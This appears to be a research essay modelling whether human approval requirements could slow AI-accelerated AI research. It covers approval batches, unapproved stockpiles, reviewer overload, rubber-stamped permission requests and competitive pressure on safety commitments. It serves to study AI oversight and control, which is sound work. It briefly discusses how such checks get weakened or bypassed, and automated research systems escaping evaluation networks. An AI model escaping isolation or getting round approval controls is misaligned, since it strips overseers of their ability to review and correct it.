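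Approval has an even larger effect in Davidson and Houlden's model, because progress there is fast from the start. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. A month-long approval would make that doubling take nearly four times as long. Their benchmark of three years of AI progress in one year requires 24 software doublings. If each needed half a month of approval and research stopped meanwhile, the approvals alone would fill the year. Ten years of progress in one year requires 80 doublings, so five-day pauses for approval at each doubling would rule it out.

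Those results depend heavily on the assumption that research stops. If existing systems kept working, as they do in Lifland's modelling of a waiting period, the delay would be shorter. Ord notes that if research continues but benefits from improvements only after a fixed delay, growth can still be faster than exponential, although it can't become infinite in a finite time.

### How fast the slowed pace would be

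Steady growth can still be fast. Ho and Whitfill's older estimate of today's pace is about threefold growth a year, or one doubling every 7.6 months, so one doubling a month would be about 7.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of one doubling every 4.5 months, which would make monthly doublings 4.5 times as fast as today's pace.

Davidson and Houlden's three-month doubling time would reduce the ratio to three, but they define a doubling differently, as any improvement that is as useful for research as having twice as many AI researchers. They think greater capability makes software double faster by this measure than by training efficiency alone. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace within a year suggests all three figures may understate what the leading companies can now do.

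A one-month approval time is too short to keep progress near its historical rate. Once research time is negligible, approval would have to take as long as the target doubling time, which is about 7.6 months for threefold growth a year, or 4.5 months if software is to double every 4.5 months. A developer who can find the next improvement in a day would have to leave it unused for at least 4.5 months, which is a much stronger demand than careful review.

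Ord warns that fast AI progress could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. If AI progress became ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating, the world would still go through a decade of AI development every year. Many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion come from that speed alone.

The delay could be useful even if the final pace were high. In the illustration with r = 1.5, a one-month approval for each doubling adds ten months over the ten doublings that improve software a thousandfold. Amodei's hoped-for "extra year or two" over the same ten doublings would require about five to ten weeks per doubling. People would get most of that time at regular intervals, with a new system to examine in each. None of these growth models shows whether this is as good for safety research as a single long pause.

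### Human judgement as a share of the work

Models can represent human involvement as a fixed wait, or as a share of the research, such as choosing projects or judging results, that people always do at the same speed. If that share is h, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1/h, which is tenfold for a 10% share. In the future research project that Kwa sketched, review took 22 of 42 days, so speeding up everything else could make the project at most about 1.9 times as fast.

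Amdahl's law assumes that AI can't take over any of the human share. In practice a company that is short of human judgement might partly make up for it with more AI work, for example by running twenty experiments to settle a question that a good researcher would have settled by intuition. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how far this can go. Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity, in which people and AI each have a weight in producing research. If human input stays fixed, its weight is h, and AI labour grows without limit, then for any σ below 1

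**maximum speed-up = (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ))**

The weight measures how much human input matters at the start. With a weight of 10%, a 1% increase in human judgement would initially raise research output by about 0.1%.

| Weight on human input | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 3.3 times | about 120 times |

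The middle column gives Amdahl's law again, because doing human and AI tasks one after the other is mathematically the same as an elasticity of 0.5. With a 10% weight on human input, the limit is less than twofold at an elasticity of 0.2, so a million AI researchers would achieve little more than a few would. At 0.8 the limit is 10,000-fold, and other constraints would almost certainly take effect first. At 1 or above there is no limit.

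*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies the same method to computing power, assuming an elasticity of about 0.83 between research labour and computing power. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up today's software progress only about 30 times. With a 10% weight on computing power, the same elasticity would allow a 100,000-fold speed-up, so an error in the weight matters as much as one in the elasticity.

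These limits apply to research effort, and software progress may speed up by less. Davidson and Houlden use a λ of 0.6 for the gain from more researchers working in parallel. If all extra effort had that effect, a tenfold increase would make software progress only about four times as fast. Progress would then slow down, because effort stops growing when human input limits it, while improvements keep getting harder to find. Each doubling would take longer than the last, whereas a fixed approval time allows a steady pace for as long as the AI can find improvements quickly enough.

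Approval would behave more like the second model if reviewers had to examine all the research behind each doubling. With r at 1.5, every doubling takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before, so the tenth takes 64 times as much as the first. If reviewing time grew in proportion and the first approval took one day, the tenth would take 64 days. A fixed approval time assumes that people can judge the tenth doubling as quickly as the first. They might manage this by reading only a summary, or because the AI explains its work better, but the growth models can't be used to tell whether they would judge well.

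An approval requirement is meant to set the elasticity of substitution for one task to zero, since no amount of AI labour counts as an authorised person's consent. It has much less control over the weight, because a company could keep the human signature and give AI nearly all the thinking that used to come before it. The rule would then still require a person, but would take up much less of that person's time.

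### What nobody has measured

The elasticity between human judgement and AI labour is unknown. Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't be used for it, because their data contain no separate measure of human judgement or AI labour. There is no good estimate of the weight on human judgement either.

Better estimates of r would help show how fast software would improve without approval. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. They concede that testing ideas at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, which only a few organisations could afford.

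Even good data may not settle whether an explosion is coming. Ord points out that when growth is close to the dividing line, very small changes can determine whether an explosion occurs, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence for an explosion but don't show how long returns will stay above 1. Ord suggests that leading companies report their generation times, particularly for main training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows.

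Generation times would reveal more about the effect of approval if companies also recorded when each improvement was ready, approved and put into use, and what research went on in between. Those dates would make it possible to separate the time approval added from the time the project would have spent waiting for chips anyway. A company could also give comparable projects different approval times and measure how much the longer waits slowed progress. It would also have to record how large an improvement each approval let through, because that is needed to convert a delay of a month per decision into a delay per doubling.

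## Whether limiting approvals limits progress

An approval requirement delays each decision, and one decision can cover a small change to a training recipe or an entirely new model. A month's wait for each decision therefore doesn't limit software to one doubling a month, as a month's wait for each doubling would. Progress could accelerate even if approval is already the slowest step and both reviewers and developers follow the rule.

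### How much one decision lets through

An approval batch is all the changes that take effect on one human decision. If each batch contains b doublings and people make a decision every a months, software can improve no faster than

**b/a doublings a month**

The same relation links Ord's generation time and doubling time. The table shows what the limit allows if people make one decision a month.

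| Doublings per batch | Doublings a year | Improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | about 4,000-fold |
| 2 | 24 | about 17 million-fold |
| 4 | 48 | about 280 trillion-fold |

People make twelve decisions a year in every row. The bottom row is probably unachievable, since Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that software could become only about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits.

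Each batch of improvements could also be larger than the last. If the first three monthly batches contain one, two and four doublings, software improves 128-fold in three months, compared with eightfold if each contains one. Ord gives an example with smaller gains of 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued for a year, software would improve about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10% a month.

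Developers have a reason to submit changes in larger batches. If each review takes a month, reviewing ten changes one after another takes ten months, but reviewing them as a single proposal takes one. Batches may also grow without anyone deliberately bundling changes. Chan and colleagues point out that if automation speeds up AI progress, a single decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today.

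The standard growth equation helps show when batches would grow. Suppose people approve everything the AI systems have found since the last decision once a month. Between decisions, the systems keep doing research but can't use what they find. The next table assumes that the first month's research produces one doubling and that λ is 1. Like the earlier calculations with a fixed wait, it is an illustration, not a published result.

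| r | Doublings in each of the first six monthly batches | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | about 4 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.4 | about 11 |
| 2 | 1, 1.3, 1.9, 3.0, 5.2, 9.9 | about 22 |

When r is above 1, each batch is larger than the one before. In the long run, each contains about r times as many doublings as the last, so at r = 2 the batches end up doubling in size every month. The same condition, r above 1, makes progress accelerate without approval. So if batches can be any size, monthly decisions don't prevent acceleration.

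### The unapproved stockpile

Approving everything once a month would still slow the loop considerably. At r = 1.5, the same equation gives infinite progress after about three and a half months without approval, but about a 2,600-fold improvement in software after six months with monthly approval.

Without an approval rule, a better training method can help with research as soon as the developer puts it into use. Under the rule, it must be approved at the next decision before it can help find further improvements or enlarge the research workforce. The rule therefore interrupts the feedback from better software to faster research, as well as delaying each improvement. This is the best reason to expect it to slow an intelligence explosion.

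Limiting the size of each batch interrupts the feedback further, but it leaves some improvements waiting for approval. Suppose AI systems find two doublings a month and reviewers approve one. After six months, six doublings are in use and six are waiting. If the company dropped the rule, the waiting six could all take effect at once and make the software 64 times better.

That example assumes that the systems keep finding two doublings a month. In the growth equation, the rate of discovery depends on how good the approved software is and how hard the remaining improvements are to find. If people approve doublings at a steady pace, discovery eventually settles at r times that pace, so finding two doublings for every one approved corresponds to r = 2. At r = 1.5, with one doubling approved a month, the systems would find one and a half a month, and six months would leave a stockpile of three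 doublings, or an eightfold gain. If r is below 1, discovery eventually falls behind approval and any stockpile runs out. A higher r makes the stockpile grow faster, and it would also have made software progress more explosive without the rule.

Releasing the stockpile would also speed up research. Six doublings at once would make the automated workforce 64 times as productive. At Davidson and Houlden's median 1.23-fold speed-up for each doubling of the workforce, discovery would speed up about 3.5-fold, from two doublings a month to about seven.

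The full 64-fold gain might not arrive on the day the rule ended. Better prompts and tools can take effect immediately, but a new training recipe requires a training run. A single run could include six months' worth of recipes, and developers could also use part of the stockpile to shorten the run, as in Forethought's analysis of retraining. If they used two of the six doublings this way, a 90-day run would take about 23 days and still deliver a 16-fold gain, provided all the improvements made training more efficient. Improvements that worked separately in small trials also might not add up in a full-sized model.

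Hardware would keep growing during the delay. Ord's version of the growth equation sets AI labour equal to computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers even without newly approved software. If hardware grew 3.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI's computing spending, a company that held back software for six months might release it onto about twice as much hardware. More chips would also allow more research, which would add to the stockpile of unreleased software.

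Long approval times might shift research towards hardware, if developers favour whatever takes effect soonest. Forethought ranks chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting as the next quickest improvements after software. New chips still take many months to produce, so a one-month wait for software approval would probably not change developers' plans, but a year's wait might, unless the rule also covered chips designed by AI.

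### What the rule has to cover

Approval interrupts the feedback only if it covers every way an improvement can help with research. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can put improved systems back into research "almost immediately", and that companies use these systems internally first. A company could develop several generations in private, each helping to build the next, and ask for approval only when it wanted to release the last one. The decision to use a system internally therefore matters most for speed.

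The rule also has to cover more than weights and training methods. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it better tools, instructions or scaffolding (software that organises the model's work and passes information between copies of it). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques of this kind, along with ways of choosing among a model's answers and producing better data for fine-tuning.

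The survey measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute an unimproved model would need to perform as well. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, a much larger model trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. Most of the techniques in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

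These gains do not translate directly into software doublings. Many of them helped with only one kind of task, and some made the model need more computing power to run. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its results on many tests as much as using more than nine times the training compute, but each answer then took about ten times as much compute. On fixed hardware, a company could then run only a tenth as many AI researchers, though each would be better at those tasks. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models they covered are now old, so their figures are a poor guide to how much today's systems could gain. But the figures show that a rule covering only new training runs would have missed large, inexpensive improvements.

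Such a gap would matter more if the gains kept accumulating. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he thinks these improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. If reviewers approve one doubling a month and unapproved tools make every model four times as useful, the tools provide a single gain of two doublings, after which software still improves by one doubling a month. But if better models kept making better tools possible, and these added half a doubling each month, software would improve by 18 doublings a year instead of 12.

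Testing creates another gap, because reviewers need evidence about a change and the developer often has to run the changed system to get it. If the system writes useful research code during its trial, it is already helping to find the next improvement. The rule would have to allow tests while keeping the work done in them out of the developer's research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require developers to run some evaluations of automated research systems on isolated networks, so that the systems can't escape or leak research results. The same isolation could also keep a system's work out of the developer's research until reviewers approved the system.

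### Limits on size, timing and release

A minimum interval between approvals limits how often software changes, but not how much it changes each time. If AI systems find two doublings a month regardless of which software they use, each monthly approval covers two doublings and each quarterly approval covers six, so both schedules allow 24 doublings a year. A longer interval slows progress only if delaying the use of improvements in research also slows discovery. This effect can be large. In the growth equation with r = 1.5, moving from monthly to quarterly approvals reduces the improvement after six months from about 2,600-fold to about 36-fold. But the second quarterly batch is still larger than the first, so progress still accelerates.

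Limiting the size of the change per approval has the opposite weakness. If each approval allows at most one doubling but reviewers can grant one every week, software can still double up to 52 times a year.

Limiting both the capability gain per approval and the frequency of approvals would work like a direct limit on the rate of capability gains. If each approval allowed one doubling and approvals were at least a month apart, capabilities could double at most 12 times a year, however quickly AI systems found improvements.

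Enforcing a limit on the size of changes requires measuring each proposal before it takes effect. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress…* (2025) recommends that companies measure their software progress every two months, counting better prompts, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as well as better training methods. If software doubles every month, two doublings could take effect between measurements, which is too many to enforce a limit. Reviewers would also have to measure changes in combination, since two changes that each add half a doubling might add more than one doubling together.

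The choice of scale also affects how strict the limit is. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially. If each approval allowed a fixed gain in rating points, the odds could grow by the same percentage each time, whereas a fixed increase in the odds would be a smaller percentage each time. General AI capability has no agreed scale, so a limit that looked constant to a regulator could become much looser or tighter as systems improved.

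Releasing a stockpile in stages would avoid a sudden jump. Six waiting doublings, for example, could take effect one a month. But if the AI systems kept finding two doublings a month, another twelve would have joined the stockpile by the time the original six were in use. Releasing three a month would clear the stockpile in six months if discovery stayed at two a month.

Discovery probably wouldn't stay at two doublings a month, because faster release would give the AI researchers better software. In the growth equation, discovery rises towards r times the new pace of release, which at r = 2 is six doublings a month. While r stays above 1, discovery eventually outpaces any steady rate of release, so the stockpile would keep growing unless the developer slowed the research itself.

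A developer could set a maximum size for the stockpile of improvements waiting for approval. Yudkowsky's improvements counter stopped a system after too many changes without validation, and a similar rule could stop capability research when the stockpile reached its maximum. With a maximum of two doublings, a sudden release could make software at most four times better. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to prepare ways of pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres, which could help enforce the maximum. The pause would have to cover the search for improvements as well as their use, and safety research could continue only if the developer could keep it separate from capabilities work.

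## How reviewers behave when proposals outrun them

Calculations with a fixed approval time assume that a reviewer is free whenever a proposal arrives. In practice, reviewers have other proposals to review, so the delay also depends on how busy they are. Overloaded reviewers add more delay, but this may not help a rule meant to slow AI progress, because organisations rarely leave an overloaded queue alone and most of the ways they relieve it shorten the delay.

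### How a queue forms

In the simplest model of a queue, proposals arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order. Some need longer than others. The average time from submission to decision is

**review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. If a proposal needs a day's work on average and nine arrive every ten days, utilisation is 90%. The average proposal then takes ten days, nine of them spent waiting. It would take two days at 50% utilisation and 100 days at 99%. The time climbs steeply because a reviewer with little spare time needs a long time to clear the backlog from a few difficult proposals or a sudden rush.

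If proposals arrive faster than the reviewer can decide on them, the backlog keeps growing. Suppose two arrive each day and the reviewer can decide on one. After 30 days, 30 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait about another 30 days for a decision.

A backlog like this builds up when the AI systems can work on many improvements at once, or carry on while they wait for approval. It can't build up if each proposal depends on approval of the one before, because the systems would have nothing new to submit.

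When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can assess them, an organisation can let proposals wait, hire more reviewers, spend less time on each proposal, check only a sample or hand the reviewing to AI. The table shows how each choice affects the delay when two proposals arrive each day and each needs a day of careful review.

| Response | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Let proposals wait | about 30 days after a month, 90 after three months |
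| Divide them among three reviewers | 3 days |
| Spend 0.4 days on each | 2 days |
| Review 40% fully and approve the rest unread | 5 days for those reviewed, none for the rest |
| Have AI review them and a person sign | perhaps minutes |

The full delay remains only if reviewers let proposals wait. Hiring more reviewers removes most of the waiting but keeps the day of careful reading. The other three responses reduce the reading as well.

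When the delay comes from congestion, reviewers can remove much of it by being slightly less careful, even if nobody decides to abandon the rule. At 90% utilisation, a reviewer who spends 10% less time on each proposal lowers utilisation to 81% and cuts the average wait for a decision from ten days to under five.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that went through this kind of overload. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

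Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The company responded mostly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without commenting stayed at around half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting as before.

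Chan and colleagues suggest that automating routine work could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but note that companies might use that time to advance capabilities instead. At this company, the median reviewer did not write more reviews with comments, even as AI took over most of the coding.

Delays grew at first. Among merged pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth initially took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. He and colleagues attribute the fall to work that bypassed careful human review, since reviews had not returned to their earlier speed.

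Careful review still took time at this company, but it applied to fewer changes. Requiring a person to approve every change would stop developers from skipping approval, but reviewers could still approve changes without reading them. Exempting minor changes would give developers a reason to call more of their changes minor to avoid review.

The company had little visible reason to go back to slower review. Its merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss outages and problems that build up slowly.

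The study covered one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools and a public target for output. The researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, but for most of the changes in review they had only a single company-wide trend, so they can't show that AI alone caused those changes.

### Attention across other software projects

Human review has thinned in a similar way in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others.

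Multiplying output by comments per line suggests that the total number of comments barely changed, or rose by perhaps a third at most. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it fits the pattern at He and colleagues' company, where people kept giving about the same amount of written feedback and spread it over more work.

People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was usually about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but that gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally. Review fell most clearly for 42 bulk accounts, which each merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the end of the study period. Part of that drop came from a changing mix of projects, since the rate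 fell only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Time pressure may not be the only reason review becomes less thorough, since one might expect even hurried reviewers to check these contributors' work more carefully.

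Human work can still hold back a project's final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. Using all three generations of coding tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

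AI agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If that value also held for AI research, and human input had a weight of 10%, unlimited AI labour would speed up research by a factor of at most about 2.2.

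Nobody knows whether it holds there. Ordinary software has to find users, and developers may not want to release three times as many products just because code takes less effort to write. Review is only one of the stages that might be slow. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that fully autonomous agents cannot release software directly, so the 30% figure also leaves out any effect they have on releases.

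Demirer and colleagues found that human stages limited output, whereas the company in He and colleagues' study met its target by removing people from much of the review. These findings are compatible because a human step can slow work while it remains in the process, and the slowdown gives managers a reason to remove it.

### What happens to repeated approvals

Coding agents provide a more direct test of human approval, because some ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

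Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

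Testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic published the results to support replacing human approval with its automated check. Still, 13.6% is so low that even testers who caught several times as many of the commands would have missed many.

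Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Experience seems to change both how and how much people supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

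Interrupting an agent can be a good way to supervise it, but it doesn't slow the agent as waiting for approval would, because the agent keeps working until someone interrupts it.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It says business customers who use the check complete about 25% more pull requests, but doesn't say how much the customers who chose it differed from the rest. Approving a request takes only seconds, but an agent that stops for permission may wait much longer for its user to come back, and removing the request also removes that wait.

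Users reject 39% of the whole plans an agent asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must come from users who wanted something different. But a plan is also easier to judge than one command out of hundreds, and users see it when they are already thinking about what the agent should do.

That favours asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions, although larger approval batches also make the rule a weaker limit on speed.

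### Why close attention is hard to keep up

Reviewers face difficulties besides repetition. *Comprehension Audits* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose the skills they need. It also describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI made them worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, and did not make them significantly faster on average.

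A reviewer who has lost touch with the code needs longer to judge a change properly. If the deadline stays the same, that reviewer has a stronger reason to trust the system's own summary, so careful reviews could become rarer as well as slower.

Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. If a company named the person responsible for each approval, reviewers would have a reason to take their time. They might, however, avoid blame by refusing proposals they had no time to read, which would also slow progress.

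### Sampling and AI review

Checking a sample takes far less time than checking everything. *Comprehension Audits* proposes that auditors question staff about a few pieces of research each quarter. If staff failed to understand 25% of the research, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand 5%, auditors would need to check 90 pieces for the same chance.

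Those numbers are good for detecting that a company has stopped paying attention. They protect much less against a single dangerous change, which the auditors would probably never select. Sampling also causes little delay, because work continues unless an audit finds a failure. If one does, the company has to hold back releases that depend on the work in question.

AI review can cover every proposal, and AI companies already rely on it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and concluded that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company adopted it after the amount of code its engineers merged grew eightfold, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

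Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. *Comprehension Audits* quotes a researcher there, who posts as roon, saying staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output. He thought people were still reading the code only a generation or so of models earlier.

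Under an approval requirement, reviewers could still use an AI tool to summarise each proposal, repeat its tests and point out the riskiest parts. Suppose a careful review takes five days and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, so that the average proposal takes 50 days, including the wait. If AI help halves the review time with no loss of care, the reviewer is busy only 45% of the time and the average falls to about four and a half days, a cut of more than 90%.

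At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. People who did examine the AI-written work seem to have taken longer to review it, although it may have been more complex in ways the comparison missed.

### Limiting what reaches the reviewers

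An organisation can also keep reviews careful by accepting fewer proposals. Armin Ronacher's *The Final Bottleneck* makes this argument for software projects that receive more AI-written code than people can read. Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, which limited how much code reviewers received. Now that AI has removed that limit, he argues, projects have to restrict what comes in, because a bigger queue only postpones the overflow.

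His example of an overflowing queue is OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Many such requests can no longer be merged because the rest of the code has changed, and their authors may have lost interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting outside work for a while.

Proposals that pile up under an approval rule can go stale. If half of them no longer fit the current system, lifting the rule would cause a smaller jump in capability than if all of them still did. But AI agents could probably update old proposals much more easily than human volunteers can, so staleness may do little to shrink the jump.

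A company doing AI research could limit how many proposals may wait for review at once. With a limit of 20 and one careful decision a day, no proposal in the queue would wait longer than about 20 days, and reviewers would not have to hurry to clear a backlog. The agents would presumably submit the most valuable improvements and bundle the small ones, so the limit would do more to protect the quality of review than to slow progress.

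Ronacher doubts that restricting the inflow will be enough if the speed of writing code keeps rising. He describes an alternative in which machines turn customers' complaints into code, other machines review it overnight and people "rubber stamp in the morning". He finds that unappealing, partly because machines can't take responsibility for the result, but he doesn't claim to know how else people could keep up.

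### How far the software evidence carries over

Code review is meant to be fast. A team that cuts a two-day review to an hour without losing quality has improved its process, and nobody at He and colleagues' company had the job of preserving a delay. A company that required approval in order to slow down could treat unusually quick approvals as a warning sign, and could also set a minimum wait.

The difference is smaller if the rule is meant to ensure careful checking and the delay is only a welcome side effect. Reviewers would then face much the same choice as those in these studies, with colleagues waiting for their answer and competitors moving ahead. An outside regulator would have less reason to hurry than a colleague would, but none of these studies looked at outside regulators.

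The number of decisions also matters. If every AI-made change to a training method, tool or data set needed approval, reviewers could face a stream of small requests like the ones programmers now approve almost automatically. If only new models and major training runs needed approval, they might face a few dozen decisions a year. Those would be more like the plans that users reject 39% of the time, and a company could give each one weeks of attention without building a backlog. The company would then need another control for the smaller changes.

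## Whether developers keep a rule that slows them down

A company could hire enough reviewers, give them weeks for each decision and still drop the rule because a competitor was about to overtake it. How soon its leaders would face that choice depends on how far ahead the company is and whether its competitors have to wait too.

### A lead as a budget for delay

Suppose two developers improve their software equally fast, and one is two months ahead. If only the leader adopts an approval requirement, and this adds a month to each doubling, the other developer catches up after two doublings and passes it on the third. A developer acting alone can therefore be delayed by about as much as its lead before it falls behind. An approval requirement uses up more of that lead with every doubling, unlike a one-time postponement of a single project.

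Leads among the top companies are short. The top place on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Epoch also estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

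If research stops during the wait, a one-month approval for each doubling adds ten months over ten doublings. The table shows how much of this delay leads of different lengths would cover.

| Lead | One-month approvals it covers | Longest wait per doubling it covers over ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1 | 5 days |
| 4 months | 4 | 12 days |
| 6 months | 6 | 18 days |
| 12 months | 12 | 36 days |

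A delay of the same length also leaves a developer further behind as progress accelerates. In the earlier illustration with r = 1.5, the first doubling takes three months without approval. A leader that starts two months ahead of its rival but waits a month for approval at each doubling loses its lead after two doublings. By the time it finishes its fifth, the rival, which does not wait, has finished its ninth and has software 16 times as good.

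These comparisons are rough because Epoch's index covers models that outsiders can test, and a company may have better ones in private. Amodei thinks that a company at the front accelerates the whole field, so slowing the leader might also slow its followers a little. Second place may be bearable, since he argues that a company there can still pull others towards safer practices, though less powerfully.

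A developer can also wait longer without losing its lead if research continues during the wait. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks in total, well under a seven-week lead. The 60-to-90-day version would delay it by about two months, which would use up all of that lead if only one company adopted it.

### What the companies have promised

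The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if its models became too capable for its safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version commits it to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

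In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions, and delay if it needs time to do so.

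If a careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. That is also when a company has most reason to hurry.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reported that it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable.

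A pause may do little good if it hands the lead to a less careful developer, but a promise that lapses when competitors get close can't guarantee any particular amount of delay.

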